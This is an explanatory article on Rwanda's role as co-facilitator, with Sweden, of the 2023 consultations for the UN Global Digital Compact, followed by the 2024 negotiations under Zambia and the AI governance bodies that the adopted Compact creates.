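# Rwanda as co-facilitator of the UN Global Digital Compact

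## What the Compact is and how Rwanda came to help lead the talks

The Global Digital Compact is a non-binding United Nations agreement on digital cooperation and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). World leaders adopted it in New York on 22 September 2024, at the UN's Summit of the Future, as an annex to a longer agreement, the Pact for the Future. The UN's *Global Digital Compact* page describes it as the "first comprehensive global framework for digital cooperation and governance of AI".

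Rwanda co-led the first stage of the work with Sweden. From October 2022 to October 2023, their UN ambassadors consulted governments, companies, engineers, academics and civil society on what the Compact should contain. Zambia's ambassador then replaced Rwanda's, before there was a draft, and helped lead the negotiations on the text.

During that year, Rwanda's ambassador signed letters and summaries jointly with Sweden's as co-facilitators of a process that belonged to all UN members, so those documents are a poor guide to what Rwanda itself wanted. Rwandan ministers and officials meanwhile continued to speak for their own government.

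### Where the idea came from

In September 2020, on the UN's 75th anniversary, member states adopted a declaration in which they promised, among other things, to cooperate better on digital technology. Secretary-General António Guterres followed it a year later with a report, "Our Common Agenda", whose proposals ran from climate change to peace and security. One of them was a Global Digital Compact that would "outline shared principles for an open, free and secure digital future for all". The report named seven digital issues, which the Swedish and Rwandan ambassadors, Eneström and Gatete (2023), in *Proposed roadmap for intergovernmental process on the Global Digital Compact*, later copied into their first plan of work:

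- connecting all people to the internet, including all schools
- avoiding fragmentation of the internet, meaning its break-up into networks that no longer work together
- protecting data
- applying human rights online
- introducing accountability criteria for discrimination and misleading content
- promoting the regulation of AI
- treating the digital commons, such as open data and open-source software, as a global public good

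AI was one of seven items, and the report already favored having the UN promote its regulation. A government could agree to discuss AI at the UN and still not want that. Guterres could not commit anyone to his proposals. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, took up his report in a November 2021 resolution, under which the Compact's co-facilitators received their mandate.

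### How co-facilitation works

When the Assembly wants a text that all its members can accept, it often asks its President to lead consultations, and the President passes the job to one or more Permanent Representatives (countries' ambassadors to the UN). *The GA Handbook* (Ruder, Nakano and Aeschlimann, 2017), a guide to Assembly procedure published by Switzerland's UN mission, describes the President as an officer with a one-year term, no vote and very little formal power, who relies on moral authority and the ability to bring people together. Two ambassadors working on the President's behalf, called co-facilitators, are in much the same position. They can call meetings and circulate drafts, but they cannot make governments agree.

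The two co-facilitators normally come from different regions, as Kenji Nakano, chief of the UN's General Assembly Affairs Branch, explained in IPS's *How a UN General Assembly Meeting is Organized* (2023). All fifteen pairs on the United Nations list of appointments for the Assembly's 2022–23 session came from different regions. Most also paired a rich country with a poorer one, such as Luxembourg with South Africa, Canada with Tunisia or Finland with Tonga. The exceptions included Ireland and Qatar, which are both wealthy, and Guyana and Thailand. In 2026, the United Nations' *Co-facilitators and Co-chairs for the intergovernmental processes* still lists cross-regional pairs, including Iraq with Bulgaria and Georgia with Botswana.

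The likely reason is the need for consensus. A government that distrusts one ambassador can take its worries to the other, and each can easily reach a regional group that the other would have to approach as an outsider. The difference in income also matters on digital questions, because countries that build most of the technology tend to want different things from an agreement than countries that mostly import it.

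Co-facilitators control much of the procedure. In January 2023 Eneström and Gatete sent governments a calendar that listed the subject of every thematic meeting as "to be announced later". This left the choice of themes to them, although they invited comments. They also decided when each group would be heard, with civil society, youth and academics on 3 February and companies and the technical community a week later. They circulated guiding questions before each of that spring's eight thematic meetings, known as deep dives.

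In wording the themes, the co-facilitators replaced two of Guterres's recommendations with topics. He had written of promoting the regulation of AI and avoiding internet fragmentation, and they scheduled meetings on "Artificial Intelligence and other emerging technologies" and "Internet governance". This is what one would expect of chairs who had to keep every government in the talks.

Co-facilitators also have influence through their summaries, because they decide which interventions to record and how prominently. *Global Digital Compact Issues paper* (Eneström and Gatete, 2023), a letter to all governments dated 1 September 2023, summarises what the co-facilitators had heard. Its passage on climate mentions electronic waste and the growing energy consumption of digital technology without attributing either concern to a country, so readers cannot tell from it whether Rwanda, Sweden or neither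 pressed the point.

Co-facilitators also draft the text under negotiation, which is probably their largest power because governments then argue over that wording. Rwanda never held this power. IISD's *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft Outlines Objectives, Ways to Achieve Them* (2024) recounts that the co-facilitators, by then Sweden and Zambia, circulated the Compact's first full text, the zero draft, in April 2024.

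From that point they gradually lose control of the text. Ruder and colleagues describe how a facilitator circulates "compilation texts", in which square brackets show which government wants to add, replace or delete which words. Their invented example is a resolution on chocolate, from which the European Union and the G-77 (the main group of developing countries) both ask to delete the word "Swiss". Once there is a tentative agreement, the draft can go into a "silence procedure", under which it counts as agreed if no member objects before a deadline. If members reach consensus, the President can table the text in his or her own name. Otherwise, the Assembly adopts a procedural decision and may ask for more consultations at a later session.

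The Compact carried that risk as well. Under the October 2023 letter appointing the second pair, it would be annexed to the Pact only "if intergovernmentally agreed" (United Nations, 2023). Agreement creates a political commitment but no legal duty. Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, except for decisions on what members must pay towards the UN's budgets, and each government is responsible for carrying out what it has accepted.

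### The appointment of October 2022

Csaba Kőrösi, the Hungarian diplomat who presided over the Assembly that year, appointed the first pair on 27 October 2022. It was one of more than a dozen such appointments he made within ten days. Nine days earlier he had chosen the ambassadors of Germany and Namibia, another European and African pair, to prepare the Summit of the Future as a whole.

He chose Sweden's Permanent Representative, Anna Karin Eneström, who already had experience in a similar role. According to the United Nations, the previous Assembly President had appointed her and Kenya's ambassador, Martin Kimani, in May 2022 to lead talks on financing peacebuilding.

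Claver Gatete, Rwanda's Permanent Representative, was an agricultural economist by training. He had been governor of Rwanda's central bank from 2011 to 2013, finance minister until 2018 and infrastructure minister until 2022, according to the United Nations' *Claver Gatete* (2023). He had also worked for the UN Development Programme in Kigali and served as ambassador in London. Besides his work on the Compact, he co-facilitated the 2023 forum on financing for development with Portugal's ambassador. The president of the UN's Economic and Social Council appointed them in a letter published by ECOSOC (2023). The forum opened on 24 April, the same day as the Compact's deep dive on data protection.

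No known public statement from Kőrösi or the Rwandan government explains the choice of Rwanda. The UN's list of appointments includes the resolution, the date and the two names, but no reason. Eneström and Gatete gave no reason either when they wrote to governments in January 2023; they thanked Kőrösi for entrusting them with the task, then turned to the calendar.

Rwanda had an unusually high profile in digital diplomacy for a small, low-income country. President Paul Kagame co-chaired the Broadband Commission, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications) and UNESCO founded in 2010. Kagame has described its purpose as "equitable access to high-speed internet". He also initiated Smart Africa, an alliance of African heads of state that, according to Digital Watch, began with seven countries and works towards a single digital market for the continent.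 In April 2022 Rwanda became the eighth member of the Digital Cooperation Organization, another intergovernmental group, according to the organization's *Rwanda* profile. Two months later Rwanda hosted the ITU's World Telecommunication Development Conference in Kigali.

This record would have made Rwanda an easy candidate to defend, but it does not show why Kőrösi chose it. Region may have mattered as much, because a European co-facilitator needed a partner from another region. When Rwanda left the role a year later, Sweden stayed and another African country filled the vacancy, which is consistent with this explanation. The Broadband Commission's *Contribution to Global Digital Compact 2023* (2023) welcomed Rwanda's appointment, but little can be concluded from that, because the Commission published it more than six months after the appointment and Rwanda's president was one of the Commission's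 two chairs.

### The Nairobi consultation

The Compact's first regional consultation took place in Nairobi on 5 and 6 December 2022, less than six weeks after the co-facilitators were appointed and before they had held any meeting of their own in New York. According to the United Nations' *Report on the Global Digital Compact- Africa Consultations*, the governments of Kenya and Germany, not Rwanda, convened it with the office of Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology. Similar meetings were to follow in Mexico and India. Participants from governments, companies, civil society, universities, international organisations and the technical community discussed three themes: sustainable development and human rights; a free and secure internet; and AI and other emerging technologies.

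On AI, the meeting recommended:

- using the technology responsibly for public purposes such as education, health and climate
- giving Africa a stronger and more consistent presence in the bodies that set technical standards, including the International Organization for Standardization and the ITU's standards arm
- deliberately limiting the harm that AI might do to jobs and economic opportunity in Africa
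- investing steadily in public awareness and skills
- deploying AI on the basis of evidence
- balancing regulation against innovation, with many kinds of participant involved in making the rules
- treating the Compact as a "living document" and a continuing forum

These are broad enough that few governments would object. The small-group discussions behind them were more specific. Members of one group agreed that AI offered Africa more opportunities than risks but disagreed over whether companies could regulate themselves or had to share that task with public authorities. The group also wanted organisations to disclose when they use AI to process personal data, and the Compact to be linked to binding legislation. A second group favoured a common approach through the African Union and asked for principles that would be binding "to an extent". A third suggested a tax to pay for universal access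 to AI, since large technology companies have a data advantage over small start-ups.

Linda Bonyo, who leads the Nairobi-based Lawyers Hub, argued that Kenya had been importing policy without regard for local conditions or the views of its own professionals, while Europe promoted its regulations abroad and the United States promoted its technologies. A global text such as the Compact can repeat this problem if African governments have little part in writing it. Participants made a similar point under another theme, insisting that Africa "is not just a market for technologies".

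The meeting opened only five days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A speaker from the UN's industrial development agency described these uses of AI and related tools: machine translation, smart lenses and blockchain in Ghanaian farming, and satellite and drone images for managing invasive bush in Namibia.

Rwanda played a modest part in the Nairobi meeting. Yves Iradukunda, permanent secretary of Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation (the ministry's senior civil servant), opened the second day. He said much remained to be done before the Compact would reflect the needs of the people it affected, particularly in Africa. He announced that Rwanda would hold national consultations so that more people could contribute, and in his closing remarks he urged the other participants to do the same in their own countries. He was speaking for his government in Kigali, and the summaries of his two speeches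 contain no mention of Gatete's new role in New York. At least four people from Rwanda answered the meeting's anonymous survey. One hoped to leave with a better understanding of what the Compact was, which suggests that the organisers of a national consultation would have had a lot to explain.

It is doubtful whether Rwanda held one. The closest known event is a meeting in Kigali on 3 August 2023, the national edition of an open forum on internet policy that many countries hold. The Rwanda Internet Governance Forum (2023) counted 230 participants from government, business, civil society and universities, the mix that Iradukunda's plan called for, but they discussed internet access, online safety, Rwanda's own AI policy and its data protection law. In the forum's report, only the UN's resident coordinator in Rwanda, Ozonnia Ojielo, refers to the Compact, in a recorded message urging people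 to "come together" around it. The summary of the speech by Paula Ingabire, the minister for ICT and innovation, does not mention it.

The timing was poor as well, since the last deep dive had ended in June. Kigali hosted a two-day East African forum on AI, cybersecurity, data governance and the digital divide (Rwanda's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Minister of State Prof. Nshuti Manasseh concludes the 10th East Africa Internet*, 2023), but it was a regional event and closed on 5 September, four days after the co-facilitators had issued their summary. Rwandan officials may have consulted people on the Compact in smaller meetings without publishing the results, but there is no known public record of the national consultations that Iradukunda announced.

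## The consultations of 2023 under Rwanda and Sweden

Eneström and Gatete held their own consultations between January and June 2023, almost all of them in New York. In the road map of 16 January, they reserved ten full days for deep dives, the first on 28 February and the last on 14 June. They planned to write up the results over the summer and present them to ministers in September, with negotiations to begin at the end of the year.

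Governments and observers met first, on 30 January, in a session that the UN broadcast live. Stakeholders met on 3 and 10 February. Eneström later summed up these early meetings in *Remarks on the ongoing process of the UN Global Digital Compact*, written with Gatete for UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. They wrote that participants had asked for a narrower digital divide, affordable and useful internet access, and work on digital skills and trust.

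### The themes

On 22 February the co-facilitators sent out a revised calendar, the United Nations' *Roadmap for the intergovernmental process on the Global Digital Compact* (2023), with eight deep dives instead of ten and a theme for each.

The co-facilitators had dropped 13 March as a date for New York, and used that day to hold two 45-minute round tables in Geneva, at an annual UN forum on the information society. Yannick Tona, an adviser at Rwanda's mission in New York, moderated the session with civil society, and Johan Ekerhult, a Swedish diplomat, moderated the one with companies and the technical community. According to the programme, ITU's *Global Digital Compact Informal Roundtable discussions* (2023), participants were invited to give views on the "six topics" of the deep dives, although the calendar already had eight. Tona's role, which was to draw out other people's opinions,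 is one of the few known tasks in the process that a Rwandan official other than Gatete carried out.

The table shows when each deep dive finally took place, according to the United Nations, and the closest issue in Guterres's 2021 report.

| Date (2023) | Theme | Closest issue of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March | Digital inclusion and connectivity | Connecting all people and schools |
| 13 April | Internet governance | Avoiding fragmentation |
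| 24 April | Data protection | Protecting data |
| 8 May | Human rights online | Applying human rights online |
| 25 May, morning | AI and other emerging technologies | Promoting the regulation of AI |
| 25 May, afternoon | Digital trust and security | Accountability for discrimination and misleading content (in part) |
| 14 June, morning | Global digital commons | Digital commons as a public good |
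| 14 June, afternoon | Accelerating progress on the SDGs | None |

The clearest addition was the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 aims that UN members set in 2015 for 2030. In the letter that accompanied the calendar, Eneström and Gatete (2023) wrote that they had noted "strong support" for including the goals, so they would consider them throughout and also make them the last theme. The idea was partly their own, since they had already described the goals as an important basis for the process in January, before the first meeting.

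The theme of digital trust and security was only partly new. It replaced Guterres's proposal for accountability criteria on discrimination and misleading content. The co-facilitators' guiding questions for the meeting on this theme, reproduced in Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General issues policy brief for Global Digital Compact*, also covered scams and other crimes, conflicting rules between countries and between platforms, and trust labels and audits for products, including AI models. They put algorithmic bias in the questions on human rights instead. The co-facilitators gave no separate reason for adding trust and security, and wrote only that the themes as a whole reflected views from the first consultations.

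### How the deep dives worked

Each meeting opened with one or more briefers, followed by governments and stakeholders. Eneström and Gatete (2023) told governments in March that they would choose briefers for their technical expertise, consider gender and region across the series, and ask briefers not to speak solely for their own organisations. The first briefer was Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the head of the ITU.

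Kőrösi, who had appointed the co-facilitators, spoke at the data protection meeting on 24 April and devoted much of his speech to women's access. Kőrösi (2023) said that some 1.1 billion women in low- and middle-income countries lacked mobile internet, and that men were 21% more likely than women to get online, and 52% more likely in the least developed countries. He asked for a quicker understanding of the consequences of digital change, including AI, and for regulation that kept up, rather than for a slowdown.

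On 2 May, six days before the meeting on human rights, the co-facilitators cut each remaining deep dive from a full day to three hours and scheduled the last four over two days. Eneström and Gatete (2023) explained that the earlier meetings had not needed a full day and that they hoped the shorter format would keep governments engaged. The change reduced the total time for the five remaining themes from 30 hours to 15.

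### The AI deep dive of 25 May

The meeting on AI moved from 2 June to the morning of 25 May. In their invitation, Eneström and Gatete (2023) put three questions to participants:

- How can governments and others move from principles to practical measures for applying AI in different contexts, and how can they align those measures?
- How can regulators and innovators work together to promote new technologies "while protecting human and planetary safety, human agency, and fundamental rights"?
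- What measures would ensure that AI and other emerging technologies help to achieve the SDGs?

The questions were about how to steer AI, on the assumption that it would spread. They did not cover whether the UN needs a new body for AI or whether any rules should be binding, which were the harder questions for governments. Some speakers raised these issues themselves.

The briefers were Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, and a Microsoft representative not named in the invitation. Marcus favoured a strong international role in regulating AI, and in Fox News' *AI expert taps UN officials* he described consulting people at the UN and UNESCO about how to create an international agency to do this. No public record is known of what either briefer told the meeting. Both came from American institutions, which was odd given the co-facilitators' commitment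 to geographical balance, although that commitment applied to the consultations as a whole.

Governments could speak only through delegates in the room, though their colleagues at home could watch online. Stakeholders could take part remotely. The in-person rule probably hurt small missions most, because few of them have an AI specialist in New York. Each speaker had three minutes, so even without briefers, three hours left room for only 60 speeches, fewer than one for every three UN members.

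Several participants published their statements. In *Statement of the Group of 77 and China*, the Cuban diplomat Guevara Rodríguez (2023) began with unequal access. He suggested that the Compact could explore norms and regulatory standards on the use of AI for development, provided that developing countries took an effective part in writing them. He also asked governments to consider giving developing countries preferential access to advanced technologies and ending "discriminatory restrictions", probably meaning export controls and sanctions. Rwanda belongs to the G-77, so he was formally speaking for it too. But the statement is weak evidence of Rwanda's own priorities, because it had to be acceptable to more than 130 governments.

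Singapore, also a G-77 member, was more specific. Wong (2023), in *Intervention by First Secretary Matthew Wong of Singapore*, made three proposals:

- **AI for public benefit.** Governments should direct more effort and investment to uses that serve the SDGs. His example was a Singaporean system that detects three major eye conditions.
- **Shared testing tools.** UN agencies could develop free tools with which organisations check their own AI systems. Singapore offered its toolkit, A.I. Verify, as a model.
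- **Data infrastructure.** Secure exchange of data across borders would help small and developing countries, which otherwise lack the data that AI development requires.

All three rely on investment and voluntary action, whereas Denmark put regulation first. Its chief policy adviser, Rendtorff-Smith, argued in *Global Digital Compact deep dive on AI and emerging technologies* that rules should cover everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI, but conceded that governments still understood the technology poorly.

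The demand for binding law came from outside national delegations. Kevin Casas-Zamora leads International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. He warned that AI could spread disinformation during elections and that a few companies controlled systems on which democracies depend. In his *Statement at the Global Digital Compact informal consultation* (2023), he asked for a comprehensive, legally binding convention on AI to be considered in the Compact.

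Some of these positions are compatible, since a government could want both Singapore's testing tools and Denmark's regulation. The disagreements were over whether rules should be binding and how much technology and training richer countries owed poorer ones. Rwanda is not known to have made a statement in its own name at the meeting, which Gatete co-chaired.

### Civil society's complaints

Data Privacy Brasil (2023), a research association, registered for the AI meeting but did not get a chance to speak, so it published its prepared speech. Its researcher Paula Guedes had planned to call for binding regulation under an authority that could impose sanctions, for impact assessments before organisations use an AI system, and for bans on social scoring and on facial recognition in policing and public safety.

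The day before, Access Now and 34 other civil society organisations (2023) had already written to Eneström and Gatete about the human rights meeting of 8 May. In *Civil Society Participation in the United Nations Global Digital Compact Process*, they thanked the co-facilitators for trying to involve stakeholders, but objected to the halving of the meetings, to the cut beginning with human rights, to the preference given to governments, UN agencies and companies, and to the lack of any clear method for choosing speakers. Some organisations had been confirmed as speakers but then could not speak.

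The signatories accepted that the earlier deep dives had ended ahead of time. But civil society had mostly spoken last in those meetings, often around the fourth hour. As the co-facilitators argued, a meeting of a little over four hours does not need a full day, but cutting it to three hours removes the part in which civil society was heard. Organisations could still send written statements, which the signatories considered inadequate, particularly if nobody published them or took them into account in the summaries.

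They made six requests:

- clear criteria for the order of speakers, balanced across stakeholder groups
- a reserved part of each session for civil society
- a summary after each deep dive
- publication of all written statements in one place
- renewed circulation of the registration and speaker forms before each session
- further consultation by the UN's technology envoy, including at RightsCon, a digital rights conference in Costa Rica that June

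The only known response was informal. In August, the advisory network of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that includes Sweden but not Rwanda, reported that civil society had held follow-up conversations with one of the co-facilitators. Its *FOC-AN Proactive Advice* (2023) does not identify which one. The network welcomed the conversations but remained concerned about "the lack of public accountability and transparency". The June deep dives kept the three-hour format. At the end of June, one of the signatories, Global Partners Digital, still considered the role of non-governmental stakeholders an open question in its *Food for thought* (2023).

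Later consultations came somewhat closer to what the organisations had wanted. By April 2024 the technology envoy's website carried more than 550 written contributions on behalf of over 6,000 entities, according to a letter from the second pair of co-facilitators published by the United Nations (2024). That pair also held separate sessions for stakeholders. There is no evidence that the letter of May 2023 caused either change, and Eneström and Gatete had already set aside days for stakeholders in February 2023.

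### The Secretary-General's proposals on AI

In May 2023, while the deep dives were still under way, Guterres published the policy brief *A Global Digital Compact* (United Nations, 2023). It was far more specific about AI than the co-facilitators' questions. He argued that companies were rushing their systems to market before they were explainable or reliable, and that self-regulation by industry would not be enough.

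Guterres's main institutional proposal was a high-level advisory body for AI. Experts from governments, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society would meet regularly to review how countries and industries governed AI, and could recommend international measures and standards. The official version of the brief also lists an urgent research effort with industry to make AI safe and "aligned with human values". It recommends that governments consider requiring a minimum share of AI investment to go to governance and alignment, creating a fund for research on existential risks, and banning uses that human rights law cannot justify. Separately, Guterres proposed an annual Digital Cooperation Forum to follow up on the whole Compact.

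The brief has one connection to Rwanda: Guterres referred readers to the Kigali Declaration for an account of what universal internet access requires. The declaration was produced by the ITU conference that Rwanda hosted in 2022 and was not a statement of Rwandan policy.

The advisers to the Freedom Online Coalition complained that Guterres had issued the brief before anyone had analysed the contributions to the consultations, and so appeared to be setting the agenda alone. They also feared that his proposed forum would duplicate or replace the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the UN's annual meeting on internet policy for governments and stakeholders. On 4 August, before governments had begun to negotiate the Compact, his technology envoy opened nominations for the AI advisory body.

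### The Issues Paper

Consultations outside New York continued over the summer. Participants from 32 African countries met in Cape Town on 4 and 5 July (UNECA, *Stakeholders provide inputs to the UN Global Digital Compact*, 2023). There, Léon Juste Ibombo, the Republic of the Congo's digital minister, asked for AI training data in languages besides English and Chinese. On 1 September, Eneström and Gatete issued their summary, the Issues Paper, which is less than three pages long.

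Eneström and Gatete graded the level of agreement with some care but did not define their terms. The table shows their wording for the main subjects.

| Wording | Subject |
|---|---|
| "Broad consensus" | The IGF should continue to play a key role |
| "Strong support" | Stakeholders should share in governing the internet |
| "Broad support" | Digital technology can speed up progress on the SDGs |
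| "Convergence" | The Compact could promote trust and security and address harmful content |
| "Emerging convergence" | Countries need to build digital skills and capacity, with more investment in mobile access |
| "Emerging" issue | AI; environmental sustainability |

Rwanda and Sweden reported consensus only on keeping an existing organisation, which required no new commitment. Some governments were wary of going further. The United States, for instance, argued in its written contribution that expert bodies elsewhere could handle some of the topics better.

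The co-facilitators wrote that the Compact could help connect the 2.7 billion people who were still offline, but they set no deadline or sum of money. Guterres had used the same figure in his brief but also proposed targets, including $100 billion in pledges for connectivity by 2030 and a million trained "digital champions", a quarter of them in Africa. The Issues Paper has one sentence on the gender divide, which it describes as a "cross-cutting issue" that involves equal opportunities for women and girls as well as the risks they face. The paper does not include Kőrösi's figures from April.

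AI is more prominent in the letter than the word "emerging" suggests. The co-facilitators opened with it, admitting that in January they could not have imagined how much public attention it would attract that year. AI had been on Guterres's list from the start, so "emerging" probably meant that governments had not yet decided what they wanted to do about it. The co-facilitators recorded agreement that AI could raise productivity and help with the SDGs, and a need for a better common understanding of its risks. In 2021 Guterres had proposed promoting regulation of AI, but the letter listed it as one of several "potential means to address some risks".

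The co-facilitators also noted an emphasis on a "human centric approach" and on "transparent and equitable risk-based approaches" to AI. Under a risk-based approach, obligations grow with the harm a system could do, so a tool that helps decide who receives medical care would face stricter rules than a spam filter. Governments that disagree about regulation can all endorse this principle because it does not specify who assesses the risk or what happens to systems that fail. The co-facilitators did not define "human centric", which is even vaguer.

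The co-facilitators' paper omits much of what they had heard. It does not mention a binding convention, military AI, languages in training data, or the G-77's request that developing countries help write AI standards. It does not refer to the digital commons by name, although an entire deep dive was devoted to them. It also leaves out the complaints about participation, and refers instead to an "unprecedented level of informal consultations" with thousands of stakeholders.

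The most important omission is that Eneström and Gatete did not name any specific AI institution, such as a scientific panel, a forum or Guterres's advisory body, for which nominations had closed the day before. They reported that the Compact should not duplicate existing forums, but also that the UN should identify and fill gaps in its response to new technology. Governments could therefore cite these points either for or against a new AI body.

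The co-facilitators may have left the subject out because governments disagreed, because Rwanda or Sweden had doubts, or because the two did not want to prejudge the negotiations. Their joint letters do not show which reason applied, or whether Rwanda wanted such a body.

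## Zambia's appointment, the negotiation and the Compact adopted in September 2024

On 1 September 2023, the day Eneström and Gatete issued their Issues Paper, the General Assembly adopted decision 77/568 without a vote, settling how governments would negotiate the Compact (SDG Knowledge Hub, *UNGA Decides on Elements for a Pact for the Future*, 2023). The draft decision, UN General Assembly's *Scope of the Summit of the Future* (2023), gave the Assembly's President until 31 October to appoint two co-facilitators for the Compact, one from a developed and one from a developing country. These were new appointments for a new session, so neither Sweden nor Rwanda was entitled to continue in the role.

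According to the United Nations, Guterres announced on 6 October that Gatete would head the UN Economic Commission for Africa, the UN's regional body for economic development. Four days later, the new Assembly President, Dennis Francis of Trinidad and Tobago, named Eneström and Zambia's Permanent Representative, Chola Milambo, as co-facilitators in a letter published by the UN General Assembly (2023).

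Francis gave no reason for replacing Rwanda. The most likely explanation is Gatete's new job, since he was about to become a UN official and would no longer be able to represent a government. In the same letter, Francis kept the ambassadors of Germany and Namibia, who had been preparing the summit since 2022, so he was not routinely replacing co-facilitators. But this explanation is an inference, and Gatete had not yet left his post. On 16 October, the leaders of the IGF addressed him as both "outgoing" co-facilitator and Rwanda's ambassador, in a letter published by the Internet Governance Forum (2023).

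The same letter made early use of the Issues Paper. Its signatories, among them the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, cited the co-facilitators' point that the Compact would need regular review and proposed the IGF as the place for it.

### The drafts of 2024

Eneström and Milambo sent governments an outline on 23 February 2024. *Possible elements of the Global Digital Compact outlined by co-facilitators*, from CADE, a civil society alliance on digital policy, lists the outline's four areas of possible commitments: the digital divide and the SDGs, a safe and open digital space, data governance, and emerging technologies including AI. The zero draft followed on 1 April. It ran to 13 pages and added a fifth area, inclusion in the digital economy (SDG Knowledge Hub, 2024). Eneström and Milambo left out the annual Digital Cooperation Forum that Guterres had proposed. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's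 domain names, welcomed the omission.

They issued a first revision in May and scheduled two days of section-by-section reading for 6 and 7 June. In their letter about the meeting, Eneström and Milambo (2024) said they hoped for consensus before a UN development forum in July and planned to circulate a second revision by 20 June. The second revision came out on 26 June.

On Friday 12 July they put a third revision, Rev 3, under a silence procedure that expired the following Tuesday afternoon. Governments had little more than two working days to object, and many did. In *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found*, the commentator Javier Surasky (2024) lists the European Union, the G-77, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia among those that broke the silence. According to International IDEA (2024), the objections affected 35 paragraphs, including the principles and objectives.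 Rwanda was party to the objections as a G-77 member, but its own view of the text is not known.

The co-facilitators had published the earlier drafts but not this one. Civil society organisations complained in the *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) that they had to assess the state of the talks without an official copy. Negotiations with governments resumed on 19 August. Three days later, stakeholders could comment online for two minutes each, a minute less than speakers had at the AI deep dive in 2023. The fourth revision leaked on 28 August.

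### What governments disagreed about

On AI, the main dispute was over how much the UN should do and who should pay. Surasky compared the second and third revisions and found that the co-facilitators had weakened several provisions:

- **Funding.** The Secretary-General would no longer have to establish a Global Fund for AI and report on it within 12 months. Governments would only invite him to propose ways of raising money.
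- **Global Dialogue.** The meeting lost the word "annual" and would take place alongside existing UN events.
- **Scientific Panel.** Its task changed from conducting assessments of impact and risk to promoting scientific understanding through such assessments, which would now cover opportunities too.

Surasky describes a clash between the United States and China over the development of AI, with the EU more willing than either to restrict it. Developing countries wanted governments to treat AI as a global good, but the G-77 was divided. His account is second-hand, because the talks were closed by then, but it fits the positions governments had taken in the 2023 deep dive.

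The human rights dispute was partly about internet shutdowns. An earlier draft required restrictions on internet access to be legal, necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory. By the fourth revision, they only had to accord with national legislation and comply with international law, according to *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024) by DNSRF, a research group on the internet's naming system. This matters because a government that wants to cut off the internet can usually pass a law that allows it. *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024), from Germany's liberal Friedrich Naumann Foundation, also describes the human rights language as growing vaguer from draft to draft, and notes that Russia and China have long tried to loosen such language in UN resolutions.

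Engineers and civil society wanted to keep the existing arrangement for internet governance, in which they share decisions with governments. The fourth revision preserved the IGF's role but brought back the phrase "enhanced cooperation", which critics fear governments could use to justify new bodies of their own. The DNSRF nevertheless concluded that the internet community could "live and work with" the changes.

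### The adoption and Rwanda's vote

*Summit of the Future Highlights* (Mwangi, Bullon-Cassis and Davenport, 2024) reported that governments broke a series of silence procedures before the summit. When leaders met on 22 September, Russia proposed a last-minute amendment under which the UN would not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction.

Russia's representative, Vershinin, argued that the co-facilitators had mainly written what Western countries dictated and that governments had never negotiated the Pact paragraph by paragraph. This was an exaggeration for the Compact at least, since a section-by-section reading was scheduled in June. But the procedure does let co-facilitators decide what goes into the text, and even governments that liked the result could share that complaint.

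The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, which would prevent a vote on it. Mexico and Cameroon spoke in favour of the motion, while Venezuela (also speaking for Iran and Syria) and Belarus objected. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, according to the official record of the UN General Assembly's *3rd plenary meeting* (2024). Rwanda, Sweden and Zambia voted for it. Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua, Sudan and Syria voted against. China abstained, although its foreign ministry welcomed the Compact the next day.

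The Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote, so the only recorded vote was on procedure. Rwanda's vote shows that, like most of Africa, it preferred to adopt the package without reopening it, but is not evidence of its views on AI. Not every state agreed with the outcome, as Vershinin had announced that Russia would dissociate itself from the consensus on the Compact if the amendment failed.

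Philémon Yang, by then the Assembly's President, thanked the summit's six co-facilitators by name, including Eneström and Milambo. He did not mention Gatete.

### What the Compact contains

The non-binding Compact is an annex to Assembly resolution 79/1. Its five objectives already had their final form in Rev 3, as the draft published as UN's *GDC Rev 3* (2024) shows. In summary, governments undertake to:

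- close all digital divides and speed up progress on the SDGs
- spread the benefits of the digital economy
- foster an open, safe and secure digital space that respects human rights
- develop responsible, fair and compatible approaches to governing data
- improve the international governance of AI "for the benefit of humanity"

AI went from being one of seven issues on Guterres's list in 2021 to having its own objective in the Compact. Earlier drafts had combined it with other emerging technologies. But the Compact does not apply to military uses, which include some of the most dangerous applications of AI.

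The AI section provides for two new bodies. The Scientific Panel, an independent group of experts from different disciplines and regions, draws on existing research to assess the impacts, risks and opportunities of AI. The Global Dialogue is a meeting where governments and stakeholders discuss how to govern the technology. Neither can set rules, inspect companies or block the release of an AI system. Both supporters and opponents of binding regulation could accept the two bodies, either as a first step towards it or as a substitute for it.

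Governments also promised to help developing countries build the capacity to develop, use and govern AI. They asked the Secretary-General for "innovative financing options" but committed no money themselves. When the Compact was adopted, a UN official told the Assembly that it was not yet possible to estimate the cost of the Panel and the Dialogue, because governments had not yet decided how the two would work.

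According to the Zambia Mission to the UN's summary, governments aim to connect all people, schools and hospitals to the internet and make access affordable. They also promise national digital skills strategies, changes to teacher training and school curricula, and courses for adults. These commitments have a 2030 deadline, but the one on skills is hard to check because the third revision replaced its numerical targets with "maximum coverage" for as many people as possible. The second revision had aimed for at least 80% of people to have basic digital skills and 60% to have intermediate or advanced ones.

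The drafters also deleted the second revision's statement that closing digital divides would require "adequate, sufficient and predictable means of implementation". In exchange, developing countries gained a principle favouring financial support and technology transfer, though only "on mutually agreed terms", which in practice leaves the decision with whoever owns the technology.

### The Issues Paper and the final text

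The table compares the Issues Paper that Eneström and Gatete signed with the Compact that leaders adopted a year later.

| Subject | Issues Paper, September 2023 | Compact, September 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Governance Forum | Should keep its key role | Keeps its role | Carried over |
| Existing UN forums | The Compact should not duplicate them | No Digital Cooperation Forum; Global Dialogue meets alongside other events | Carried over |
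| Connectivity | Could help to connect 2.7 billion people | Aim of connecting all people, schools and hospitals by 2030 | Sharpened |
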